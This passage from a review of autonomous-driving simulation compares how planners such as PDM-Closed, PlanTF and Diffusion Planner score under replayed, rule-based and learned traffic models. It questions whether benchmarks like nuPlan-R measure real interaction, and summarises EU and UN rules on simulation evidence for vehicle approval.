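| IDM | 62 | 57 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 75–76 | 67 | 74 |
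| PlanTF, learned | 59–60 | 73 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner, learned | 68–69 | 76 | 63 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by 8 in *nuPlan-R* traffic. Both kinds of traffic are learned from human driving and react to the ego vehicle. A developer choosing between the planners would get opposite answers from two benchmarks that are both described as more realistic than IDM.

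*nuPlan-R* concludes that its traffic better reveals how well learned planners interact. There is a less flattering explanation. It moves only the few vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle and replays all the others, so its traffic may stay close to the recording. *MDG* (2025) lists scores under replay for three of the planners, on what appears to be the same set of ordinary scenarios:

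| Planner | Replay | IDM traffic | *nuPlan-R*'s learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 70.39 | 72.42 | 70.75 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.05 | 91.64 | 90.62 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.19 | 83.21 | 88.46 |

All three scores in *nuPlan-R*'s traffic are within a point of the scores under replay. If that traffic stays close to the recorded traffic, this would also explain why the human recording does so well there. A recording can't react, so its score mostly measures how closely the traffic follows what originally happened. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation score 85 to 90 under replay, which is the kind of traffic they saw in training, and have difficulty adapting to IDM. These planners' gains in *nuPlan-R* may therefore come from familiar traffic rather than better interaction.

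Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes at different traffic densities. In dense traffic, replacing IDM with SMART cut CaRL's score from 66 to 29 and PDM-Closed's from 62 to 46, but raised Diffusion Planner's from 16 to 27. CaRL was trained among IDM cars, which may explain its large drop. Each density had only ten scenarios, so a single crash can change an average by up to 10 points.

UniMM's test in MetaDrive was also small, with 100 scenarios. Lin and colleagues report that when UniMM replaced IDM traffic, the share of successful trips fell from 66% to 60% for the IDM policy and rose from 40% to 41% for the reinforcement learning policy. The IDM policy still did better, but its lead shrank from 26 points to 19. In a test this small, all of these changes, including the rise in collisions, could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues also don't say who caused the collisions, so the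 extra ones could be false alarms or real dangers that didn't show up with IDM traffic.

Li and colleagues' four systems also kept their ranking when reactive traffic replaced replay, although neighboring systems in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Results for individual episodes were much less stable. Replacing the traffic with a few IDM cars changed whether a crash occurred in about half of the episodes, compared with 5 to 6% when they repeated a run. The replacement also made the roads emptier, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the driver model.

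Chang and colleagues tested the largest group, 38 planners, in replayed traffic, in CAT-K traffic and in traffic from their own model. They say imitation-trained traffic often causes false alarms. To avoid this, they trained small networks through self-play, using CAT-K as a guide to human driving. Planners' scores in this traffic correlated less with their replay scores than their scores in CAT-K traffic did. They take this as a sign that their traffic reacts better, but scores in traffic that crashed at random would also correlate poorly with replay scores. If they are right about the false alarms, CAT-K is worse for testing than their model, even though it has a higher realism score (0.766 against 0.741).

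None of these studies compares simulated crash rates with how often the same software crashes on real roads, so they can show that the traffic model changes the result but not which result is right. One practical response is to report several results, as *Driving is a Game* does by testing its planner in replayed, IDM and SMART traffic.

### What developers and regulators ask for

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation for training and testing, and an automated critic looks for bad driving both on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. The post says simulated traffic reacts naturally but gives no measurements. Common simulators outside the company are less advanced. Rahmani and colleagues find that SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically rely on simple rules or replay, and that earlier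 surveys neglected whether traffic models stay valid when someone intervenes in the scene.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence if they show that their tools are credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much expertise its users need and whether it suits the purpose. Manufacturers must also validate the tools and estimate their uncertainty. The regulation mentions interaction between road users as one part of the simulated environment they might validate, but it doesn't prescribe whether traffic should be replayed, rule-based or learned, or how often simulated drivers must update.

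UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a test track. They must show that the simulation tool is valid for the situation and that its results match physical tests. The regulation doesn't specify a traffic model. Its guidance on critical situations effectively scripts a cut-in, describing it by quantities such as the other car's speed, distance and sideways speed. Matching a scripted track test is good evidence that the simulated brakes and sensors are accurate, but it can't show that a simulated driver would respond to the automated car as a human would.
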